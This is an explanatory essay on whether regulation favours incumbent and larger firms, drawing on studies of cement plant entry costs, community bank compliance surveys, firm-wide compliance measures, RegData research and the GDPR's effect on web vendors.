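Ryan could not observe what it cost to open a plant, so he inferred it from firms' decisions. In the model, firms in each market decide every year whether to enter, expand, shrink or leave. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rivals', and chooses whatever it expects to be most profitable given how the others behave. Ryan first measured how often firms made each choice, depending on their own capacity and that of their competitors. He then simulated the profits from each choice and found the costs at which the firms' actual choices would make sense.

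For example, suppose a new plant would bring in $50 million in future profits, before the cost of opening it. If companies take that opportunity 9.6 per cent of the time, the cost of entry must be below $50 million 9.6 per cent of the time. That is Ryan's estimate for the period before 1990. For the period afterwards, the estimate is 3.8 per cent. The estimated average cost of entry rose by 22 per cent, from $183 million to $223 million. These averages include the many cases in which entry would have been too expensive to consider, so the companies that did enter usually faced lower costs.

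The increase of about $40 million is at least four times the industry's own estimate for certification. Delays and fear of the coming emission limits could explain some of the difference. Changes unrelated to the law could also explain some of it, because Ryan compares the years before and after 1990 without a similar unregulated industry as a check. The inflation-adjusted price of cement fell by 38 per cent between 1980 and 1990, which may have discouraged investors well into the next decade. Any deterrent missing from the model would appear in the results as a higher cost of entry.

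### Who gained and who lost

Ryan then simulated a cement market with demand like Alabama's, once with the entry costs from before 1990 and once with the higher ones. He made this comparison both for a market that began with no plants and four potential entrants and for one that began with two incumbents, one twice the size of the other, and two potential entrants. The table shows the effect of the higher entry costs in millions of dollars, with future gains and losses counted at their present value and standard errors in brackets.

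| | New market | Market with two incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the largest incumbent | – | +33.0 (19.2) |
| Average profit per firm | −11.2 (7.9) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| Customers | −66.3 (58.4) | −63.0 (32.7) |
| Overall effect | −119.8 (49.4) | −30.1 (18.1) |

Ryan labels the second row total profit, but its value for the established market is less than half the largest firm's profit. The underlying figures roughly add up only if the row shows an average over the four firms.

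In the established market, all four firms were active in about 78 of the 200 simulated periods, instead of 132. The price was $1.44 a ton (about 2 per cent) higher. The largest incumbent's profit rose by 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from a loss of about $5 million to a gain of about $71 million.

The $33 million gain does not include the cost of the incumbent's own operating permit. At $5 million to $10 million, that cost would still leave the incumbent well ahead, but plants have to renew these permits every five years. If each renewal cost as much as the first permit, most or all of the gain could disappear.

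In the new market, firms lost even though they had fewer competitors, because they paid more to enter and competition to get in used up the extra profit they could expect later. The law therefore favoured companies that already had plants in 1990 rather than large companies as such, since a big company planning to enter a new region would also have faced the higher cost. Ryan gives no separate figure for the smaller incumbent, so the results do not show whether it gained as much for its size as the larger one.

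Multiplying the overall losses by 27 markets gives a national cost of about $810 million to $3.2 billion. Ryan rejects the higher figure as a national estimate because it assumes the whole industry has to start again from nothing. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air.

A study of existing plants' running costs would have missed nearly all of this. It would have recorded the cost of the permits, found no change in the cost of making cement, and concluded that every incumbent had lost a few million dollars. It would also have left out the higher price customers paid.

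Foreign competition is the main reason to think the incumbents' gain was smaller. Imports rose from 6 per cent of American cement consumption in 1992 to 19 per cent in 1998. Ryan argues that imports had little effect in most regions, because those regions lack the facilities to handle them, and that domestic producers had obtained tariffs against some imports. Imports would still have held down prices in some markets.

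Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) gave imports more weight in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, a later study of carbon dioxide rules for the same industry. They found that making cement producers pay for the full damage from their emissions could leave society worse off. Producers already restrict output because they have few competitors, and a carbon charge would make them cut it further. Some production and its emissions would also move abroad. Policies designed to limit both problems could bring a net benefit.

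### Utilities avoided a loss for another reason

The 1990 amendments also covered power stations, and investors apparently did not expect them to hurt the stations' owners. *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* examined share prices around June 1989, when President George H. W. Bush announced his proposals for the law. Shares in 35 electricity companies whose plants would be among the first affected did not noticeably fall. They rose over June and July, though other news could easily explain a two-month rise. Shares in 11 of 12 coal-mining companies fell after the announcement, but the evidence for coal was inconclusive.

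According to the study, regulators usually let electricity prices rise with costs, so investors expected customers to cover the added expense. An incumbent can therefore maintain its profits under an expensive rule even if the rule does not keep newcomers out.

### Is this better evidence than spending on compliance?

Evidence on entry is better than evidence on running costs for judging whether incumbents gained, because it can reflect the effect of competitors that never entered, including on the prices customers paid. But it is based on much less data. Becker and colleagues had more than 320,000 records of plants' spending, while Ryan's estimate of entry costs depends on 19 new cement plants.

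The studies of entry also give stronger evidence that the rules favoured existing plants than that they favoured large ones. The law set stricter standards for newcomers, and Becker and Henderson found that fewer plants opened where those standards were strictest. But small newcomers did worse than large ones in Dean and colleagues' data and better in parts of Becker and Henderson's. Only the cement study links fewer openings to higher profits, and incumbents in that industry have an unusual advantage because cement is so expensive to transport. If a product is cheap to transport, a company can avoid the strictest rules by building in another county and still compete for the same customers.

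## Do small banks pay proportionately more to comply?

Small American banks report spending a larger share of their running costs on compliance than mid-sized banks do. The evidence is more direct than in most industries because bank supervisors regularly ask banks what they spend on compliance. But the surveys leave out the largest banks, and they measure costs, not whether anyone gained from the rules. Low interest rates and weak demand probably did more to limit the number of new banks after the 2008 financial crisis than compliance costs, which are also a common explanation.

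### Early evidence of economies of scale

Elliehausen (1998), in *The Cost of Bank Regulation*, reviewed earlier studies for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The best of them suggested that in 1991 regulation accounted for about 12 to 13 per cent of banks' non-interest expense (roughly their overhead, such as salaries, premises and computers). Banks would have spent about half of that money even without the rules.

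Researchers had found economies of scale in complying with several regulations, so a bank twice the size spent less than twice as much. Elliehausen thought this might discourage new banks from opening and encourage existing ones to merge. Most of the compliance cost was labour, and in some studies much of that was attributed to the time of officers and managers.

One survey in the review found that the cost of starting to comply with a new rule hardly depended on how much a bank had to change. Even a bank that already does nearly everything a rule requires must pay someone to read it, check the bank's forms against it and train the staff. Elliehausen and Lowrey, in *The cost of implementing consumer financial regulations*, studied a 1991 law on how banks disclose the terms of savings accounts. Many banks already disclosed these terms, but most did not meet every detail of the new requirements.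 Preparing to comply cost an average of $29,390 per bank, again with economies of scale. For rules like this, a bank gains little from having mostly complied beforehand, unlike the unionised factories that Bartel and Thomas expected to benefit from safety rules.

### What community banks say they spend

The best-known recent figures cover community banks, local banks usually defined as having less than $10 billion in assets. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state bank regulators, has surveyed them every year since 2014. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters*, a 2016 article by economists Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, analysed what banks said they had spent on compliance in 2014.

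Of the 974 institutions that responded, the economists kept 469. They dropped those that were not commercial banks, had more than $10 billion in assets, lacked matching financial data or reported no compliance spending at all. The banks had given dollar amounts for compliance work in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal services. The averages were:

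| Bank's assets | Banks | Compliance spending | Share of non-interest expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $163,800 | 8.7% |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $268,500 | 5.9% |
| $250–500 million | 121 | $483,600 | 5.3% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 45 | $764,200 | 4.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,843,500 | 2.9% |

If the $163,800 a small bank spends on compliance is 8.7 per cent of its overhead, its total overhead is about $1.9 million. The same calculation gives about $64 million for the mid-sized bank. As a rough comparison, the mid-sized bank has about 34 times the overhead but spends only 11 times as much on compliance. If it had spent the same share of overhead as the small bank, its compliance spending would have been $5.5 million instead of $1.8 million.

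If compliance were a purely fixed cost, both banks would have spent $163,800. In practice, a bank with ten times the overhead spends about five times as much on compliance, so the cost is neither purely fixed nor fully proportional to overhead. The calculation is approximate because the published shares are averages of each bank's own ratio.

The small bank would save about $109,000 a year if compliance took up only 2.9 per cent of its overhead. For a bank with $70 million in assets and a profit of 1 per cent of assets, that is about 16 per cent of its profit, ignoring tax, which is enough to matter when the owners decide whether to sell.

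The gap was smaller when the St. Louis Fed combined the surveys covering 2014 to 2016, which included more than 1,000 banks. Compliance averaged nearly 10 per cent of non-interest expense at banks with under $100 million in assets and just over 5 per cent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. This gap of a little under twofold is probably more reliable than the threefold figure, which came from a single year with only 36 banks in the top group.

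Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of the same surveys, each with between 370 and 606 responses. He compared the smallest quarter of the responding banks with the largest quarter. In 2024 these were banks with less than $188 million and more than $922 million in assets. They attributed the following shares of their spending to compliance:

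| Type of spending, 2024 | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| Data processing | 18.0% | 11.1% |
| Legal | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| Accounting and auditing | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Consulting | 49.3% | 19.5% |

Small banks reported a higher share than large banks in every category in all ten years. The differences were statistically significant every year except in legal spending, where the difference was significant in only one year. The gap was widest for consulting, but banks spend far less on consultants than on staff. Staff costs make up about three-fifths of all compliance spending, and in that category the small banks' share was 1.4 to 2.2 times the large banks' share.

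CSBS (2025) received responses from 268 banks in 32 states. On average, they attributed 36 per cent of their accounting and auditing costs to compliance, 29 per cent of consulting costs and 13 per cent of staff costs. These averages do not separate small banks from large ones. CSBS also asked for the first time which rules caused these costs. General "safety and soundness" rules, which are meant to keep banks from failing, accounted for 27 per cent of compliance costs, money-laundering rules for 25 per cent and consumer protection rules for 23 per cent.

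Regulation fell from a near tie for first among bankers' external worries in 2024 to sixth in 2025. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), bankers again ranked attracting deposits and net interest margins as their top concerns. A bank's net interest margin is roughly the gap between the interest it earns on loans and investments and the interest it pays to depositors and lenders.

### Could the surveys exaggerate the gap?

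Small banks have a reason to overstate their costs, as the St. Louis Fed economists acknowledged. CSBS presents the results to Congress, which small banks have long asked for lighter rules. Participation is also voluntary, so the banks most annoyed by regulation may be the most likely to respond. But if every bank exaggerates by the same proportion, the comparison between them still holds. To produce a twofold gap where none existed, small banks would have to inflate their costs by twice the factor that larger ones do, which seems a lot when all of them are community banks with similar complaints.

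Shared staff time is a more serious problem. At a small bank, the person in charge of compliance may also approve loans and manage the branch, so the reported cost depends on a guess about how much of that person's time goes to compliance. A larger bank can add up the salaries in its compliance department, but that leaves out compliance work done by other staff. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Utah told CSBS that his bank had four full-time compliance employees and one part-time. His cost figures excluded time that was "hard to track", such as customer service staff checking that identity forms were accurate. If larger banks tend to omit this work while small banks include it in their guesses, the surveys exaggerate the gap. Small banks may also forget some of their managers' time, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

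Banks may also disagree about what counts as compliance. A bank with many outside shareholders would pay for a thorough audit even if no regulator required one, while a family-owned bank might not. If both bought the same audit, only the family-owned bank would call it a cost of regulation. This might explain part of the gap in accounting and auditing. In Elliehausen's terms, the incremental cost really would be higher for the family-owned bank, but because of its ownership rather than its size.

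The St. Louis Fed economists found no evidence that larger banks spent proportionately less because they complied less well. They compared the confidential ratings that supervisors give to each bank's management, and 44 per cent of the banks with over $1 billion in assets had the top rating, compared with 19 per cent of those with under $100 million.

Some of the small banks' extra spending may also come from poor management. Among the smallest banks, those with the top rating spent 6.8 per cent of their overhead on compliance, and the others spent 9.1 per cent. A bank in trouble with its supervisors may have to hire consultants and improve its records. Poor management can't explain all the extra spending, because top-rated banks in the largest group spent only 3.0 per cent.

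Small and large community banks also do different kinds of business. In 2024, the smallest quarter of banks in Siems's data had farm production loans worth 66 per cent of their core capital, compared with 24 per cent for the largest quarter. Commercial property loans were worth 122 per cent of capital at the smallest banks and 296 per cent at the largest. Rules and paperwork vary by type of loan, and none of these surveys adjusts for that. CSBS's *Too Small to Scale*, a summary of the ten-year results, accepts that regulation is "not the only culprit" for small banks' difficulties.

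Other overhead has economies of scale too. According to the Kansas City Fed, non-interest expenses are highest relative to assets at the smallest banks, with a median of 2.68 per cent in 2025 at those with under $250 million in assets. Small banks' higher relative spending on things like branches and computer systems therefore makes compliance look like a smaller share of their costs. The gap in compliance spending between small and large banks would probably be wider if it were measured against assets instead of overhead.

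None of these problems seems large enough to remove the gap, especially since it appears year after year. But the surveys cannot show how far the advantage of size extends. The largest American banks have more than $1 trillion in assets, over a hundred times the surveys' upper limit, and they face many rules that community banks do not.

### Staying below a threshold

Some of those extra rules apply only above a certain size. For example, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, put banks with more than $10 billion in assets under the supervision of a new consumer protection agency and limited the fees they could collect on debit card payments. Stricter safety rules applied from $50 billion until Congress raised that threshold in 2018.

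Economists can use a threshold to measure regulatory costs without asking banks about them. Suppose crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank $5 million a year, and every extra $100 million in assets earns it $1 million a year. A bank that could grow to $10.3 billion would earn $3 million more but pay $5 million, so it does better to stop just below the threshold. A bank that could grow to $10.6 billion would earn $6 million more, so it does better to cross.

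If all banks behaved this way, they would cluster just below $10 billion in assets, and none would have between $10 billion and $10.5 billion. A researcher could infer from this gap that avoiding the rules was worth about $5 million a year to some banks, because they gave up $500 million in assets that would have earned them that much.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used a more elaborate model of the same kind. They found that banks clustered below the Dodd-Frank thresholds. They estimated that the costs of the rules were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

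The simplest explanation is that banks exaggerate, but this method can also underestimate the cost. A bank whose assets are hard to control may cross a threshold it would have preferred to avoid, and one that expects Congress to raise the threshold has less reason to stop growing. The method also measures only the costs that begin at the threshold, not those of rules that apply to banks of every size. It would therefore be wrong to reduce the estimates from the community bank surveys by the same proportion, since nearly all the banks in those surveys are far too small for the $10 billion threshold to affect them.

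Other evidence suggests that thresholds change what banks do. Studies cited by Siems found that banks near a threshold grow more slowly, and that some avoid certain kinds of business or restructure to stay under it.

A bank can also avoid the expensive range by merging. In the example above, a $9 billion bank that buys a $3 billion one gets enough extra business to cover the $5 million easily. It is hard to show that a threshold caused any particular merger, because banks merge to save on all kinds of overhead. In the 2025 CSBS survey, 14 per cent of banks had made an offer for another bank in the previous year, and 76 per cent of those called economies of scale a very or extremely important reason. Banking Exchange reported that 85 per cent of bankers in one round of the survey said regulatory costs were important when considering offers to buy their banks.

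Thresholds can put the heaviest burden on mid-sized banks. If the rules cost $5 million a year above $10 billion, and banks earn 1 per cent on their assets:

| Bank's assets | Annual cost | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $9.9 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $10.5 billion | $5 million | 4.8% |
| $100 billion | $5 million | 0.5% |

A bank just above the exemption threshold bears higher compliance costs for its size than both its smaller and its larger competitors, because it is too big for the exemption but too small to spread the cost. Some studies of the whole economy have found the same pattern among mid-sized firms. In practice, a $100 billion bank would face further rules that begin at higher thresholds, so the burden would rise again just above each one. The community bank surveys show costs falling steadily with size, but this is true only below the first major Dodd-Frank threshold of $10 billion,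 where the surveys stop.

Laws that treat small banks more leniently, for example by exempting them from some rules, also offset some of their disadvantage. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, reported that up to 188 more community banks might qualify for less frequent examinations under a new law.

### Why did so few new banks open after 2008?

Before the financial crisis, more than 100 new banks opened in a typical year, but a few years later almost none did. Many bankers blamed the new regulations, and a fixed compliance cost would be hardest on a new bank with few customers.

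New banks also earned less from ordinary banking in those years. A bank makes money by paying depositors less than it could earn by lending or investing their money. When interest rates are close to zero, it can't cut the rate it pays depositors much further, so its margin shrinks. If the margin of a bank with $70 million in assets falls by half a percentage point, the bank earns $350,000 less a year. That is more than twice the average compliance spending of banks with under $100 million in assets. A weak economy also reduces demand for loans.

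Two Federal Reserve economists, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, tried to separate these causes in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016). They used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how economic conditions affected decisions to open a bank. They concluded that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

That leaves up to 25 per cent of the fall for regulation, or up to 25 banks a year if the total fell by 100. The estimate is weak partly because interest rates had not stayed close to zero earlier in the data, so the model's prediction of how investors would react rested on little evidence. It is also weak because the two causes can work together. Suppose that after its margin falls, a new bank would make $100,000 a year before compliance costs. If compliance costs $160,000 a year, the bank doesn't open. It would have opened if either the margin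 or the rules had stayed as they were, so there is no correct way to divide the loss between them.

In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation extended the period of extra supervision for new banks from three years to seven. Like the stricter pollution standards for new plants, this raised costs only for newcomers. The agency returned to three years in 2016, but new banks remained rare, even after interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so neither the longer supervision nor low interest rates can fully explain the shortage.

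Applications to open new banks have risen more recently. But in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, Sanneh (2026) reported research suggesting that the decline began decades before the crisis and that even sharp deregulation would not bring back the earlier numbers. If so, some longer-lasting cause must also be discouraging new banks.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, similarly found that rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of companies on American stock exchanges. They nevertheless estimated, from companies' behaviour around regulatory thresholds, that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value.

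### Did larger banks become more profitable?

The surveys show only that mid-sized banks have an advantage relative to small ones. None of this research shows that large banks gained in absolute terms, and the surveys do not measure how the rules affected customers' interest rates and fees.

The survey figures indicate roughly how much those rates and fees would have to change for larger banks to gain. A bank with $2 billion in assets that spends $1.84 million a year on compliance pays about $0.92 per $1,000 of assets, while a $70 million bank that spends $163,800 pays $2.34. If the rules allowed every bank to widen its margin by $2.34 per $1,000, the small bank would break even and the larger one would gain $1.42. If competition kept the increase below $0.92, both would lose.

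Competition from outside the industry makes a large increase in what banks charge less likely. CSBS found in 2025 that companies without a bank licence or a local office had become the second most common main competitor to community banks in payment services. These companies do not face all the same rules as banks, so they can limit bank prices, much as imported cloth limited the prices of American textile mills.

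Even when small banks close or sell, the country's largest banks may not benefit. Community banks told CSBS that their main competitors in seven of nine lines of business were other community banks. A farmer whose local bank closes may well go to another community bank nearby. When a small bank sells to a competitor instead of closing, its owners can get part of any gain from the merger through the sale price, especially if several buyers want the bank.

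The available evidence on profits concerns small banks. According to Siems, a 2016 study by Ken Cyree found that small banks' pre-tax return on assets fell after the Dodd-Frank Act, while their staff numbers and salary costs rose. It found little sign of a similar burden after a 1991 banking law. Cyree's data covered only bank companies with less than $5 billion in assets, so they cannot show how large banks did. Interest rates were also very low in the years after the Dodd-Frank Act, which could have reduced small banks' profits even without the law.

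## Does the pattern hold across the whole economy and in digital markets?

Across the American economy, firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share of their wage bill on complying with regulation. The smallest firms spend a smaller share than the largest. Economists disagree about whether more regulation reduces the number of small firms, and the effects they measure are small. In digital markets, the European Union's 2018 data protection law shifted business towards large technology companies, but much of that shift lasted only a few months. The law seems to have reduced small technology companies' profits without raising those of large ones.

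### Measuring compliance from job descriptions

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimated firms' compliance spending without surveying them, which avoids the exaggeration that may affect the bank surveys. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the final version in April 2026.

They began with O*NET, a database that describes American occupations as lists of tasks. They searched its 19,636 tasks for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", then read the matches to remove false ones, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer code. That left 829 tasks related to regulation, which they used to estimate the share of working time each occupation spends on regulation. The estimate is only 34.3 per cent even for compliance officers, because those workers also have other duties.

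They combined these shares with a government survey of jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces, covering 2002 to 2014. For each firm:

compliance share = sum over occupations of (share of time spent on regulation × wages paid) ÷ total wages

A firm with a $1 million wage bill might employ one compliance officer at $70,000 and nobody else with regulatory tasks. Its compliance spending would be 34.3 per cent of $70,000, or about $24,000, which is 2.4 per cent of its wage bill.

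The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance by the strictest definition, and 3.33 per cent by a broader one that includes tax. At the average pay in the sample, that is roughly $590 to $1,460 per employee a year. Crain and Crain's totals are many times higher, though they include much more than wages.

The measure seems to reflect real changes in regulation. It rose at credit card companies after a 2009 law restricted their fees. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after Congress relaxed environmental rules in 2005 and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to stricter ones.

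Trebbi and colleagues found that the compliance share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then falls. At the peak it is about 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. Firms with one or two employees spent about $11 per $1,000 of wages, which implies about $16.20 at the peak and $13.70 at the largest firms. On this measure, large firms have an advantage over mid-sized firms but not over the smallest. Large banks may have a similar advantage over banks just above a regulatory threshold.

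The rise and fall is clear in finance, retail and other services. It is weaker in manufacturing, where most of the older evidence comes from. Firms that operate in several states spend more than single-state firms of the same size, presumably because they have more sets of rules to follow. But single-state firms show the same pattern, so the extra state rules don't explain it.

### Why the cost peaks at mid-sized firms

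If compliance were only a fixed cost, spending on it as a share of wages would fall steadily with firm size. Fixed costs can explain why the share falls above 500 employees, but something else must hold it down at small firms.

Above 500 employees, the saving seems to come from specialists. People in heavily regulatory jobs do nearly three times as large a share of the compliance work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. A specialist paid $80,000 would add about 1.8 per cent to the wage bill of a firm with 100 employees on average pay, but less than 0.04 per cent at a firm with 5,000. A mid-sized firm may have more compliance work than its ordinary staff can handle, but not enough to keep a specialist fully occupied.

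Small firms might spend less because the rules exempt them or because inspectors rarely visit them. To separate these explanations, Trebbi and colleagues measured requirements by the hours of work that twelve federal agencies reported their new rules would take. They measured enforcement by the number of regulatory staff at those agencies. They then checked whether firms spent more on each regulatory task after requirements grew or after agencies hired more staff. Spending on about 49 per cent of the tasks responded more to requirements, and spending on 16 per cent responded more to enforcement. They divided spending on the remaining tasks equally between the two.

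The smallest firms spent 1.10 per cent of their wage bills on compliance, and firms near the peak spent 1.67 per cent. Tasks linked to requirements accounted for 0.55 points of that 0.57-point gap, while spending on tasks linked to enforcement hardly varied with size. Small firms also increased their spending less than larger ones when requirements grew. Trebbi and colleagues concluded that exemptions keep small firms' costs down, and found no evidence that lighter enforcement does so.

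The evidence against lighter enforcement as an explanation is weaker than the evidence for exemptions. An agency's staff numbers don't show which firms its inspectors visit. If the owner of a ten-person firm ignores a new rule because they don't expect an inspection, the firm's spending won't change, just as if the rule had exempted it. The staffing figures also leave out state and local inspectors. Becker and colleagues had the same difficulty with pollution control.

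### What a wage measure leaves out

Trebbi and colleagues measured wages. They also made a rougher estimate that included equipment, which showed a similar pattern. They left out outside lawyers and accountants, buildings, the cost of learning the rules when a firm starts, and investments that firms decided not to make.

They regard outside help as a minor omission, because in industry surveys it made up only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing. But small firms probably depend on it more, since few of them can employ a specialist. The gap between the smallest and largest firms is $2.70 per $1,000 of wages, or about $240 a year for a firm with two employees on average pay, who together earn about $87,000. One modest bill from an accountant would close that gap, unless large firms spend just as much on outside help in proportion to their wages.

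Another problem is how to measure the time owners spend on regulation. The method assumes that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on regulation whatever the size of their firm. Trebbi and colleagues tested this with 14 million job advertisements. Even within the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills, with a peak at about 800 employees, so the main result may be understated. However, job advertisements don't cover the regulatory paperwork that owners do themselves.

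Like Evans's cost per employee, cost as a share of wages can mislead about the cost per unit of output. Suppose wages take up 40 per cent of a small firm's revenue and 25 per cent of a large firm's, because the large firm uses more machinery. Spending of $11 per $1,000 of wages at the small firm and $13.70 at the large firm then equals $4.40 and $3.43 per $1,000 of revenue, so the large firm has the lower cost relative to revenue.

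These omissions matter most for the smallest firms, so the finding that they spend less than the largest is doubtful. The finding that mid-sized firms spend more than the largest is more reliable, because both can afford to hire their own staff. Neither finding includes the cost of entering a market. Trebbi and colleagues cite Ryan's cement study as a case where the kinds of costs they omit are of primary importance.

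### Counting "shall" and "must"

Other economists measure the amount of regulation instead of its cost. Many use RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. It counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal rules in force. Software then estimates how likely each passage is to concern each industry. A passage with 200 of these words and a 30 per cent chance of concerning dairy products would add 60 to that industry's total.

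*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2018) compared growth in each industry's regulatory restrictions with changes in its number of firms from 1998 to 2015. When an industry's restrictions rose by 10 per cent, the number of firms with fewer than 500 employees fell by about 0.4 per cent, and the number with fewer than five by about 0.6 per cent. The number of larger firms did not change significantly.

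The recession that began in late 2007 may explain part of this result. Nearly all of the effect comes from 2008 onwards, when a 10 per cent increase in restrictions was associated with about 0.8 per cent fewer firms with under 500 employees. Before 2008 there was almost no effect. Chambers and colleagues adjusted for national unemployment and output, but not for anything else that affected all industries in a particular year. If the recession was worst in industries that were also getting many new rules, such as finance, the estimated effect of regulation would include some of the recession's damage.

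Even if the estimate is right, regulation was not the main reason for the decline in small firms. Between 2007 and 2011, the number of firms with fewer than 500 employees fell by 6 per cent, while restrictions in a typical industry grew by about 19 per cent. The estimate for the period from 2008 would attribute about 1.5 percentage points of that decline to the added restrictions.

Large firms were sometimes affected too. In industries where restrictions had grown unusually fast for two years, a further 10 per cent increase was associated with a fall in employment of about 1.4 per cent at large firms and about 1.0 per cent at firms with fewer than five employees.

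Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019) examined profits as well as entry, which matters because large firms do not necessarily become more profitable when there are fewer small ones. They found that incumbents' profits tended to rise following large regulatory changes after 2000, and that regulation hurt small firms most when it coincided with heavy lobbying. This is rare evidence of an absolute gain across many industries. It is weaker than Ryan's evidence on cement because it relies on the order of events rather than a measured change in the cost of entry. Profits could also rise after a new rule because demand was growing, or because an industry that was already becoming less competitive had attracted both lobbyists and regulators.

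### Does regulation explain the fall in new businesses?

New workplaces made up 13.7 per cent of all American workplaces in 1980 and 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) tested whether federal rules were responsible for this decline by comparing 75 industries from 1999 to 2013. The comparison adjusted for permanent differences between industries and for events that affected all of them in a given year.

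Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that industries where regulation grew faster did not have larger falls in their startup rate (new workplaces as a percentage of existing ones), nor did they create or destroy significantly fewer jobs. The results were much the same when they allowed for delays, separated general rules from those aimed at one industry, and counted rules on an industry's suppliers and customers. Their explanation is that the decline occurred in both heavily and lightly regulated industries.

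Bailey and Thomas had used similar data a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. In their study, 10 per cent more regulation was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer new firms and 0.9 per cent less hiring, and the link was stronger for small firms. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, reran both studies on the same data to find out why they disagreed. The results differed mainly because Bailey and Thomas had studied the number of new businesses, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok had studied the startup rate. The version of RegData and the way of grouping industries made little difference.

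The choice matters because industries differ in their normal startup rates. If a rule deters one in five founders everywhere, the startup rate falls by 0.8 percentage points in an industry where it was 4 per cent, and by 2 points where it was 10 per cent. A model that assumes the same percentage fall in every industry will fit both exactly, but one that assumes the same fall in percentage points will fit both badly.

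This can't be the whole explanation, because even a model that fits badly should show some average fall, and Goldschlag and Tabarrok found none. A simpler reason is that their estimate is too imprecise to detect an effect as small as Bailey and Thomas's. The average startup rate in Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data was 10.6 per cent, so 0.5 per cent fewer new businesses would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. Their estimate for a 10 per cent increase in regulation has a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.26. That range includes a 0.05-point fall, so both studies are compatible with regulation deterring a few founders.

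An effect of that size would still leave most of the decline unexplained. RegData's totals grew by an average of 3.3 per cent a year in Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data. At that pace, they would have multiplied by about 2.4 from 1980 to 2007. By Bailey and Thomas's estimate, that would have lowered the startup rate by about 0.6 points, less than a third of the actual fall.

Chambers and colleagues attribute much more of the decline to regulation. They concluded that regulation was associated with most of it, using another model in which the effect of regulation depends on the industry's startup rate in the previous year. But their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of five depending on the data used. The estimated effect may also reflect ordinary fluctuations, since an unusually good year for new businesses tends to be followed by a worse one. They found a significant fall in the number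 of new businesses in only two of the five datasets.

All of these studies depend on how well a word count measures regulation. A law that relaxes a rule can add words to the code, because exemptions have to be written down. Trebbi and colleagues found that RegData's total for oil and gas extraction rose after the 2005 law that reduced the industry's obligations. Errors like this tend to hide real effects, although Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested for them and found little sign of a problem. Adjusting for each year also removes the effect of any rule that burdens all industries equally. And the federal code leaves out state and local rules, such as those on land use and occupational licences, which may matter more to someone opening a shop.

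### A privacy law and the companies behind websites

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied costly rule in a software market. Since May 2018 it has applied to organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and must protect it and report serious breaches. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

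Many of the costs of complying with the GDPR are fixed, such as a lawyer's review of an app. The law exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but only if they handle personal data occasionally and at low risk, which rules out most online businesses. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless they use data in high-risk ways. The change would cover firms of the size that Trebbi and colleagues found spent the most on compliance in America.

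Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, compared the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. These vendors supply services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. Within a week, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated.

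The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. An invented market with three vendors shows how it can rise by 17 per cent while the market shrinks:

| | Websites before | Share before | Websites after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor | 50 | 50% | 51 | 60% |
| Small vendor A | 25 | 25% | 17 | 20% |
| Small vendor B | 25 | 25% | 17 | 20% |
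| Total | 100 | | 85 | |
| Concentration | | 3,750 | | 4,400 |

The large vendor gains ten points of market share but only one customer. If the law also reduced the vendor's earnings per website, for example by limiting data collection, the vendor would be worse off than before.

The observed increase in market concentration came mainly from vendors that use personal data and from the growing shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, vendor use and market concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels. The change lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

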